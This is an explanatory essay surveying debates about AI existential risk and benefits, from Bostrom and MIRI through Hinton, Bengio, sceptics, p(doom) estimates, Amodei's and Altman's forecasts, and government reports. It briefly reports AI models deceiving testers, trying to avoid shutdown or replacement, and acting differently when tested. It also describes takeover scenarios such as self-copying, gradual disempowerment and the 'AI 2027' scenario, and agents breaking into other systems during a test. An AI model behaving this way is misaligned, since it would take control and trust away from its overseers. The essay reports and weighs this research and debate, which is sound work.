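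The claim that correction may come too late is the most complicated. Cegłowski had pointed out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not make a cat do anything. MIRI replied that a machine with an internet connection could trade stocks, hire people and copy its own code elsewhere, all without a body. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the steps more carefully than most advocates do, and presents a quick takeover, through very powerful technology or a cycle of self-improvement, as only one possibility. A slower route is also possible. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, expects companies and armies to hand over one decision after another to AI because those that refuse will fall behind, until people have no influence left. This route requires no sudden jump in capability, but it gives people many more chances to notice and change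 course.

### The argument in 2025

Language models shifted the worry from goals that people specify badly to goals that nobody chose. In the 2017 version, someone writes down a goal and leaves something out. A language model asked to fill a cauldron can explain that nobody wants a flood. But its developers don't write down its goals. They train it to predict text, then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions they like, which adjusts billions of numbers whose individual effects they mostly can't interpret.

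In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system that behaves well in training may pursue something quite different once it has more options. They describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. They consider this outcome easy to predict but hard to date, so their argument, like MIRI's in 2017, does not depend on short timelines.

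Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario, in April 2025. A fictional company uses AI to write its code, then to do its research, and each generation of systems helps to build the next. During 2027 the staff find evidence that their newest system has been deceiving them. They find it in time to act, but they have to decide whether to do so while racing a Chinese competitor. In one ending they carry on because the competitor is close behind, and the machines eventually kill everyone. In the other they slow down and people keep control, although a very small group ends up with most of the power.

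By 2025, researchers also had evidence that Bostrom had lacked. In safety tests, they had seen language models deceive people, try to avoid shutdown or replacement, and behave differently when they appeared to recognise a test. These observations make it harder to dismiss the claim about power as pure philosophy. They don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, or whether more capable systems would still do so after developers had trained them not to.

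In 2014 Bostrom called existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development. Defending this stronger claim requires arguing that training will almost always produce dangerous goals and that nobody will find a fix in time. Many people who worry about extinction, including Hinton and Bengio, do not claim this much.

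### Hinton and the advantages of digital minds

Hinton had never doubted that computers would surpass the brain, but he thought it would take a while. In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, a U of T News interview from around 2016, he said it would probably be "quite a long time" before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over, and that swarms of small armed drones were a far more urgent concern. He thought it might be a very long time before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do.

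Hinton also doubted that existing methods would get there. According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, he told Axios in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure most neural networks use to learn from their errors. He had co-authored the 1986 paper that made it famous. He assumed that the brain used a better method and that AI would improve as researchers came closer to it.

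Two experiences changed Hinton's mind, one of which involved a joke. According to Joshua Rothman's 2023 profile in The New Yorker, Hinton had drafted the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron" to an interview request from someone at Fox News, and he asked ChatGPT to explain it. When he pointed out the space before "moron", the chatbot connected the first half to the addictive drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. He had expected jokes to be among the things that would take AI longest to understand.

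The other argument that moved Hinton came from his own research. He was trying to design AI that used far less electricity by making it work more like a brain. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the more brain-like versions did save power but performed worse, largely because they could not share knowledge as efficiently. Many computers can run identical copies of one neural network on different data and then pool what each learns, whereas a brain has to pass on its knowledge slowly, in words. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said at a conference that May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In 2023 this described training better than it described chatbots in use, which did not learn permanently from each conversation. Hinton also noted that the models had far fewer connections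 than a brain yet knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person.

Geoffrey Hinton concluded that digital intelligence was probably better than biological intelligence. He told Toronto Life that he had believed the opposite for about fifty years and then "suddenly decided I was wrong". Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports similar remarks from the week he left Google. In a later panel recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he gave up another old argument for the brain, that it learns from fewer examples. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing, whereas a large language model that has already learned a lot does nearly as well as the undergraduate on a new task.

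So Hinton revised the premise about capability, and now expected machines to become smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years. He repeated the existing argument about goals and power almost unchanged, saying that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with everything else. His joke and his failed low-power designs have no direct bearing on that argument, but because of them he concluded that he would have to face it sooner than he had thought.

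The 2016 interview records what Hinton used to believe, so his account of his earlier views does not depend on his memory and is better evidence than most stories of people changing their minds. His change of sides also mattered. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist in Vancouver who advised DeepMind, called Hinton's announcement a "thunderclap" and said people notice such changes because they are rare.

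### Bengio and the date

Bengio gave the most detailed account of his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He wrote that he had previously thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it difficult to design safety measures in advance. When he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, he understood the argument about losing control but still believed that AI research was on a good course and that it was fine for a few other people to work on safety.

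He looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. The best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was also visibly better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, its makers had changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He had been working for two years on a method he thought might close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

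The new estimate also changed how much time Bengio thought researchers had to learn to control human-level AI, which would have been plenty if it were a century away. He started to read more about AI safety only after his estimate had changed, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Misuse was also a larger part of his concern than of the 2017 argument. He wrote that it takes little money or skill to turn a harmless model into a harmful one, and he feared that people would use such models against democracy and national security.

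Bengio's explanation is partly about motives. He thinks researchers, including his former self, favour reassuring arguments because it is painful to accept that their life's work may be destructive. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known the safety arguments for some time but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and that love rather than fear had moved him. The two accounts are compatible. He learned from new evidence when the danger might come, and he cared about that date because of his family. But researchers' motives don't determine who is right. Sceptics can reply that fear for a grandchild also distorts judgement, and Bengio admits that he probably still has biases.

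### Hofstadter's dismay

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind in 2023 for a more personal reason. In June 2022 he had published nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later he described to an interviewer the feeling of having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to rival the human mind. He had also thought that real thinking required loops in which a system perceives itself, but language models seemed to do a good deal without them.

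Hofstadter was afraid of AI before ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He feared that creativity, music and humour would turn out to be shallow tricks that a program could copy. In 2023 he added that people might soon be as far below machines as cockroaches are below people. Neither fear depends on machines seeking power. Hofstadter revised the same premise as Hinton and Bengio, but he was most upset by what the machines' success implied about human beings.

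### Researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun, Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the same systems in 2023 and drew different conclusions. Some of their objections concerned what AI could do, and these are now easier to judge. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

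**Yann LeCun** agrees that machines will one day surpass people, but he argues that language models won't get there, because they learn from text and lack the working model of the physical world that even a house cat uses to predict what its actions will do. He also rejects the claim about power, as he has long held that somebody would have to build in the drive. He rejects the claim about correction too, and says engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by building it, finding the faults and fixing them. He compares demanding a solution now to asking someone in 1930 to make turbojets safe before anyone had invented one.

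LeCun's doubts about language models are much less convincing now that systems can carry out a long proof or a day of programming, which looks a lot like planning. His point about the physical world holds up better, because proofs and code hardly test it. But even if he is right about that, the problem is only postponed, because he proposes to build machines that predict the results of their actions and choose the ones that best serve their objectives, within guardrails. Such a machine would be more like the agent in Bostrom's argument than a chatbot is, and its safety would depend on the guardrails.

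The jet-engine comparison is the strongest part of LeCun's case, and advances in AI do not refute it. Engineers have found and fixed many faults in AI systems after release. The reply is that an AI system, unlike an engine, might hide its faults from testers, and that people survive to investigate a plane crash but might not survive an AI catastrophe. The strength of this reply depends on whether dangerous systems would first give harmless warnings. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio's 2024 reply to the sceptics, mentions his many debates with LeCun on the matter. The two still disagree and remain friends.

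**Gary Marcus** has argued since before ChatGPT that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and need to be combined with explicit, rule-based reasoning. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He disputes the claim about capability, at least for current systems. He also thinks extinction is unlikely, because people are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet. Even so, he signed the pause letter in 2023 and has argued that unreliable AI in the hands of careless companies or criminals is dangerous whether or not it is intelligent.

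AI progress has not stalled where Marcus expected it to, but his complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, so a system that often goes wrong can still succeed by trying again. Its success in those fields is weaker evidence of how well it would do work that is harder to check. The best reply to Marcus is to accept the complaint and add that a powerful system is worrying if its developers can't predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about training. Marcus also argues that killing everyone would be difficult, but that depends on what a much more capable machine could do, which can't be settled by looking at existing systems.

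In a 2019 New York Times article, **Melanie Mitchell** objected to the idea of a machine that is intelligent enough to outwit humanity but doesn't realise that people do not want it to follow their instructions to a lethal extreme. In her view, intelligence is inseparable from common sense, values and the social world in which people acquire them. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder than We Think*, she also criticised the assumption that progress on narrow tasks is progress along a single scale towards general intelligence. She and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Most of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but the majority was slightly smaller at the end than at the beginning.

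Language models have partly vindicated her. As they became more capable, they also became better at grasping what people mean, so the literal-minded broom now looks like a poor guide to how such systems fail. The counterargument is that a system can understand people's wishes without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does. Bostrom had allowed for this by defining intelligence as skill in reaching goals, whatever they are. His definition leaves room for a capable machine with bad goals, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Her doubt about a single scale of intelligence has held up less well, since the same few models have improved at mathematics, programming and language together, although they still have odd gaps.

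Hinton was impatient with the more basic objection that language models merely predict the next word and do not understand anything. He told Rothman that to predict the next word really well "you have to understand what's being said". At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, according to R&D World, he added that people understand language in much the same way as the models do. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a system might find other ways to predict well. It also matters less to the existential case than either side tends to assume, because a machine that plans well enough to take control is dangerous whether or not philosophers agree that it understands anything.

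By 2025, some critics of the argument were pointing out that the events it describes had not happened. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described one. He argued that human researchers had made every major advance in design and that progress was getting more expensive. He compared his estimate of annual research spending, which grew from $52 billion to $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

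The exam is a bad measure of this because nobody can score above 100% and the best models were already close to that, so the gains had to shrink. El Louadi also describes "AI 2027" as a prediction of near-certain ruin, which ignores its second ending. His observation that humans were still supplying the ideas was reasonable in 2025, but it soon became dated because AI now does part of the research. People still choose the goals, pay for the computers and decide what to release, and an AI system that improves itself without them is still a forecast.

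Better AI has not changed the minds of the three best-known sceptics, partly because none of their arguments depends entirely on AI being weak. Progress since 2023 is strong evidence about whether very capable machines are possible and how soon they might come, but much weaker evidence about what such machines will pursue or whether people will catch the mistakes in time.

### P(doom)

As the argument spread, people began to sum up their view of it as a *P(doom)*, their stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The term follows the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. For years it was shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among people who already knew the argument.

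The term "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, reached newspapers after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio gave reporters a reason to ask about it. Fast Company and Australia's ABC News explained the term in July, and in December Kevin Roose of the New York Times called it Silicon Valley's "grim new A.I. metric". By 2024 an Australian rock band had named its record label after it. A number makes a good headline and lets reporters ask everyone the same question, but it also makes very different answers look alike.

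| Person | Date | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | About 20% | AI takes over |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", including through human misuse |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
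| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if anyone creates superintelligence |

A reporter could truthfully quote Christiano at 20% or 50%, depending on the definition used. Hubinger may well be more worried than Amodei, even though his figure is lower, because it covers only extinction in the next ten years. Irving's figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so a person who thought that unlikely could agree with him and still give a small overall number.

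In June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was a p(doom) above 50%, but he gave 10% to 20% after taking into account that other well-informed people disagreed with him. Few people who quote a p(doom) say whether they have made this adjustment.

Risk estimates also depend on how people combine the probabilities. In his 2023 list of questions and answers on catastrophic risk, Bengio treats the risk as a product of several uncertain probabilities and recommends averaging that product over their possible values. If each of the four claims in the argument has an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the product is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. By Bengio's method, a person who can't decide between these two views should average the results and say 24%. Averaging 80% and 50% first and then multiplying gives 18%. Modest disagreements about each step therefore produce large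 disagreements about the total, and two people with identical doubts can report different numbers depending on whether they average before or after multiplying.

Isaac King, a writer on LessWrong, urged people in January 2024 to stop talking about p(doom) because listeners can't tell what the speaker counts as doom, by when, or under what conditions. Others read the numbers mainly as a sign that the speaker belongs to the group that takes the subject seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who ran a foundation that funds AI safety research, had used numbers more cautiously in 2022. He said only that, in a scenario where developers build transformative AI soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

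## Claims that AI will transform human life for the better

Hopeful claims about AI were common in 2017, but most were slogans and comparisons that nobody could check. By 2025 people were giving dates, numbers and mechanisms, and the best-known claims came from people who ran or invested in AI companies. Dario Amodei, who signed the 2023 warning about extinction, has also written the most detailed account of how AI could go well.

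### Slogans and comparisons in 2017 and 2018

DeepMind had the largest ambition. Its head, Demis Hassabis, often described a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The company kept the first step as its official aim, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, quotes a 2022 version of that aim. "Everything else" presumably includes disease and scarcity, but the plan has no date and doesn't specify which problem AI would solve first.

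Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said at a televised town hall in San Francisco in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, a comparison he repeated for years. He hoped AI would help find a cure for cancer, but he also meant the comparison with fire as a warning, according to Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018). At Davos a few days later he called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018).

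Gizmodo joked that the line sounded like something a stoned member of its own staff might say. It also pointed out that AI runs on electricity and that Google had been using AI to sell its phones since 2016. When Pichai said much the same on American television in April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported it without a joke. Two articles are weak evidence, though, that the press in general had become more respectful.

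Sam Altman's hopes in December 2017 were much darker. He was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-chairing OpenAI, then a non-profit with no products to sell. In *The Merge*, he wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that it might end with electrodes in people's brains, or just with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

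Altman called a merge between people and machines "our best-case scenario". He thought that otherwise the two would be species competing for dominance, and humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main one. Hudson (2017) replied that the merge had probably not started, and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them.

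### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, less than seven months after the pause letter. Most of its sentences begin "We believe". Andreessen (2023) calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He describes a loop in which more intelligence produces more energy and more energy produces more intelligence, until physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion, but he gives no dates for any of these changes.

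According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen had also estimated that AGI could raise annual growth in the United States from 2.1% to 100%. At that rate, the economy would double every year and be about a thousand times larger after ten years. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

The manifesto also attacked the people who had signed the year's warnings. Andreessen put "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he called a demoralisation campaign against technology. He also argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of social and economic harms.

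Andreessen's argument that delaying AI is murder leaves out the possibility that AI itself kills people. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen can reply that the chance is negligible or that delay would not lower it, but then the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which calling delay murder doesn't help to settle.

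### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is much more careful. He had avoided discussing AI's benefits until then, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

Amodei starts by defining "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and his predictions are about the five to ten years after it arrives.

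He does not expect such AI to transform the world in days, because intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He names five limits on what extra intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and human trials take years.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
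- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, and an AI that respects people has to work within them.
- Physical laws are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace some animal ones.

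He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

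Amodei spends most of the argument defending the tenfold figure. He observes that the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but no one turned it into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years. And many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

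He thinks 1,000 years of progress in ten years might be possible but is very sceptical about 100 years in one, although both would be a hundredfold speed-up. The difference is that some experiments have to be done in sequence, and a three-year sequence fits into ten years but not into one, however many laboratories are working.

CRISPR supports this argument less than it seems to. In hindsight somebody should have seen its use earlier, but in the 1980s it was one bacterial oddity among many, and nobody could tell which would prove useful. Millions of AI systems doing research could investigate far more of these oddities, but they would still have to test their ideas in laboratories, so the first of Amodei's limits applies here too. His evidence makes it plausible that more talent would speed up biology a lot, but he admits that the factor of ten is a guess.

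He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because their effect was so large.

He therefore predicts that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cure most mental illness, and reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. If powerful AI arrives soon, he expects this to happen 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between about 2031 and 2036.

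Some of these predictions go beyond what the method supports. Amodei defends the one about cancer by noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. Even compressing a century of this trend into a decade would therefore fall short of 95%, so his prediction requires better treatments than the trend would produce.

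His prediction that the human lifespan could double to 150 is weaker still. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But that happened mainly because fewer children died, and slowing ageing is a different problem, as he acknowledges. He also mentions drugs that make rats live 25% to 50% longer, which is more relevant evidence but falls well short of a doubling.

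Amodei is less confident about economics. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a person would reach about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level, but only about $5,000 in five. Population growth would lower both figures. He also sees no strong reason why AI on its own should favour democracy or peace, but he thinks that if democracies control the most powerful AI, it may help democracy spread everywhere.

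### Altman's dated predictions

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman predicted that systems that "can figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

The prediction for 2026 came true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

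Altman expects further progress to come from two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up AI research, so that a decade's work might take a year or even a month. In the second, robots build more robots and data centres until the price of intelligence falls close to the price of electricity. He suggests that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next, but doesn't describe how.

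Altman's claims about people became milder as his claims about timing became more precise. In 2017 he wrote that humanity had to merge with machines or fade away. In 2025 he gave the merge half a sentence and wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 post with a message of 1 May 2026, in which he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". By then ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and many of them were worried about their jobs.

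### Why the same people voice promise and peril

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts about the dangers of AI. The first was on why machine intelligence is "something we should be afraid of". A LessWrong user later reposted both as *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. Even in *The Gentle Singularity*, he asks developers to solve the problem of controlling AI's goals before distributing superintelligence widely.

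In his earlier, hopeful essay, Amodei describes AI geniuses that cure most diseases. In its companion, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser on the day 50 million of these geniuses appear somewhere in the world. He thinks a competent official would call this the most serious threat in a century, "possibly ever".

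Both essays start from the premise that AI will become extremely capable. A machine that can't design a new medicine probably can't design a new plague either, so evidence that AI is improving should increase both hope and fear, and evidence that it has stalled should reduce both. People's other conclusions depend on what they think the machines will pursue and who will control them. Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky both accept the premise, but Andreessen dismisses the danger, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die unless development stops.

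The limits in Amodei's essay, however, give more reason to expect a delay in AI's benefits than in its harms. Legal and social constraints slow an AI that respects them, but an AI that ignored them, or a criminal using one, could skip steps such as clinical trials. Both would still be limited by physical laws and the time experiments take.

Some critics reject both the hopes and the fears. One of their arguments is about where the belief in such powerful AI came from, and another is about how technologies spread.

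### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the visions of AI as promise and as peril grew from the same ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The other movements mostly concern superhuman minds, space settlement or better reasoning.

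The 2024 paper introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the wish to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The link is partly through people such as Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. On this account, optimists and pessimists about AI both imagine a future of enhanced or digital minds spreading through space, and disagree only about whether AGI will get humanity there or kill it first. Torres, a co-author, makes the same case about "common origins" in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

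Gebru and Torres also argue, in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, whereas engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose. Developers do test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't list every use in advance, so the objection has some force whatever one thinks about the history.

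Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the critique, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions an outsider would notice at once, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance anybody, and many people who work on AI have never heard of these movements. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI might cause human extinction within 30 years. People who think it might will make it a priority, while those who don't will worry more about climate change.

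Brennan is more convincing about why people believe AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI because of what language models could do, and where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Gebru and Torres better explain how AGI became a goal. Many founders and early funders of the leading laboratories had absorbed these ideas, which helps explain why the laboratories set out to build general machines rather than useful specialised ones.

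### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to bring major changes, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building products that use it, and both of these from the much slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. ChatGPT spread faster than most earlier technologies, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of people who have tried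 a product is a poor measure of how much of their work it has changed.

In assessing AI's dangers, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it. The paper predicts that companies will keep systems they can't control out of important jobs, because failures are expensive and regulators punish them, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. It favors making society resilient to accidents and misuse over restricting who can build AI.

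Amodei also thinks institutions and experiments will slow AI down. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly a very capable AI could get around these obstacles. The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed.

AI's mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that it would remain a modest tool, and they meet one criterion in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, proving unsolved theorems. But they are weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, because a proof doesn't need a factory, customers or a regulator, and a computer can check it within days.

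AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center had been using AI models since June 2025 and ranked this one among its best tools, but human forecasters still made the decisions. The center adopted AI models quickly partly because it already compared its models' predictions with what each storm did, whereas few hospitals or schools can measure their results so easily.

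Economy-wide data so far support Narayanan and Kapoor. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is far below Andreessen's 100% growth. It is a weaker test of Amodei's forecast, because his five to ten years would barely have started even if powerful AI had arrived in 2026.

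Their argument is least convincing for AI companies themselves, which can use a new system to help build the next one without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. Slow adoption elsewhere also offers little protection against a system that goes wrong before its release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems during a test.

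## Government reports, summits and political speech

In October 2016, officials in Barack Obama's White House wrote that superintelligent machines might in theory drive humans extinct, but concluded that this possibility should have almost no effect on policy. In November 2023, the United States, China and many other governments signed a declaration about AI's potential for catastrophic harm. In February 2025, the American vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The US government's language changed again in 2026.

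Official papers help to date these changes because many people have to approve each one. If a paper includes a sentence about extinction, the government was willing to publish that sentence at the time. This is poor evidence of what ministers privately thought, and even poorer evidence of what they were willing to make law.

### Reports from 2016 to 2021

The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* contains about half a page on long-term danger. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described how an AI might design a better AI, and so on, until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee associated this scenario with science fiction and "influential industry leaders", and judged that such concerns should have "little impact on current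 policy".

The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems AI already had, and fund research on longer-term ones. That reasoning is sensible when the fears only lead people to ask for more research, but not when someone proposes to slow or halt development, as the pause letter did in 2023, because hardly anyone would want that unless they thought the danger was real.

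The argument also depended on there being plenty of time. The committee endorsed what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because a footnote in the same report gives a range of expert opinion that starts in 2030, 14 years after the report. Another passage cites a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

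Obama made a similar point in an interview with Wired, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes. He saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming. MIRI also printed extracts from the 161 public comments sent to the White House. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The AAAI told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Boeing's respondent, by contrast, thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI chose extracts on this subject, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

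The White House report described a takeover scenario but set it aside, so the AAAI's president, Subbarao Kambhampati, was mistaken when he said in 2017 that the report had left such scenarios out.

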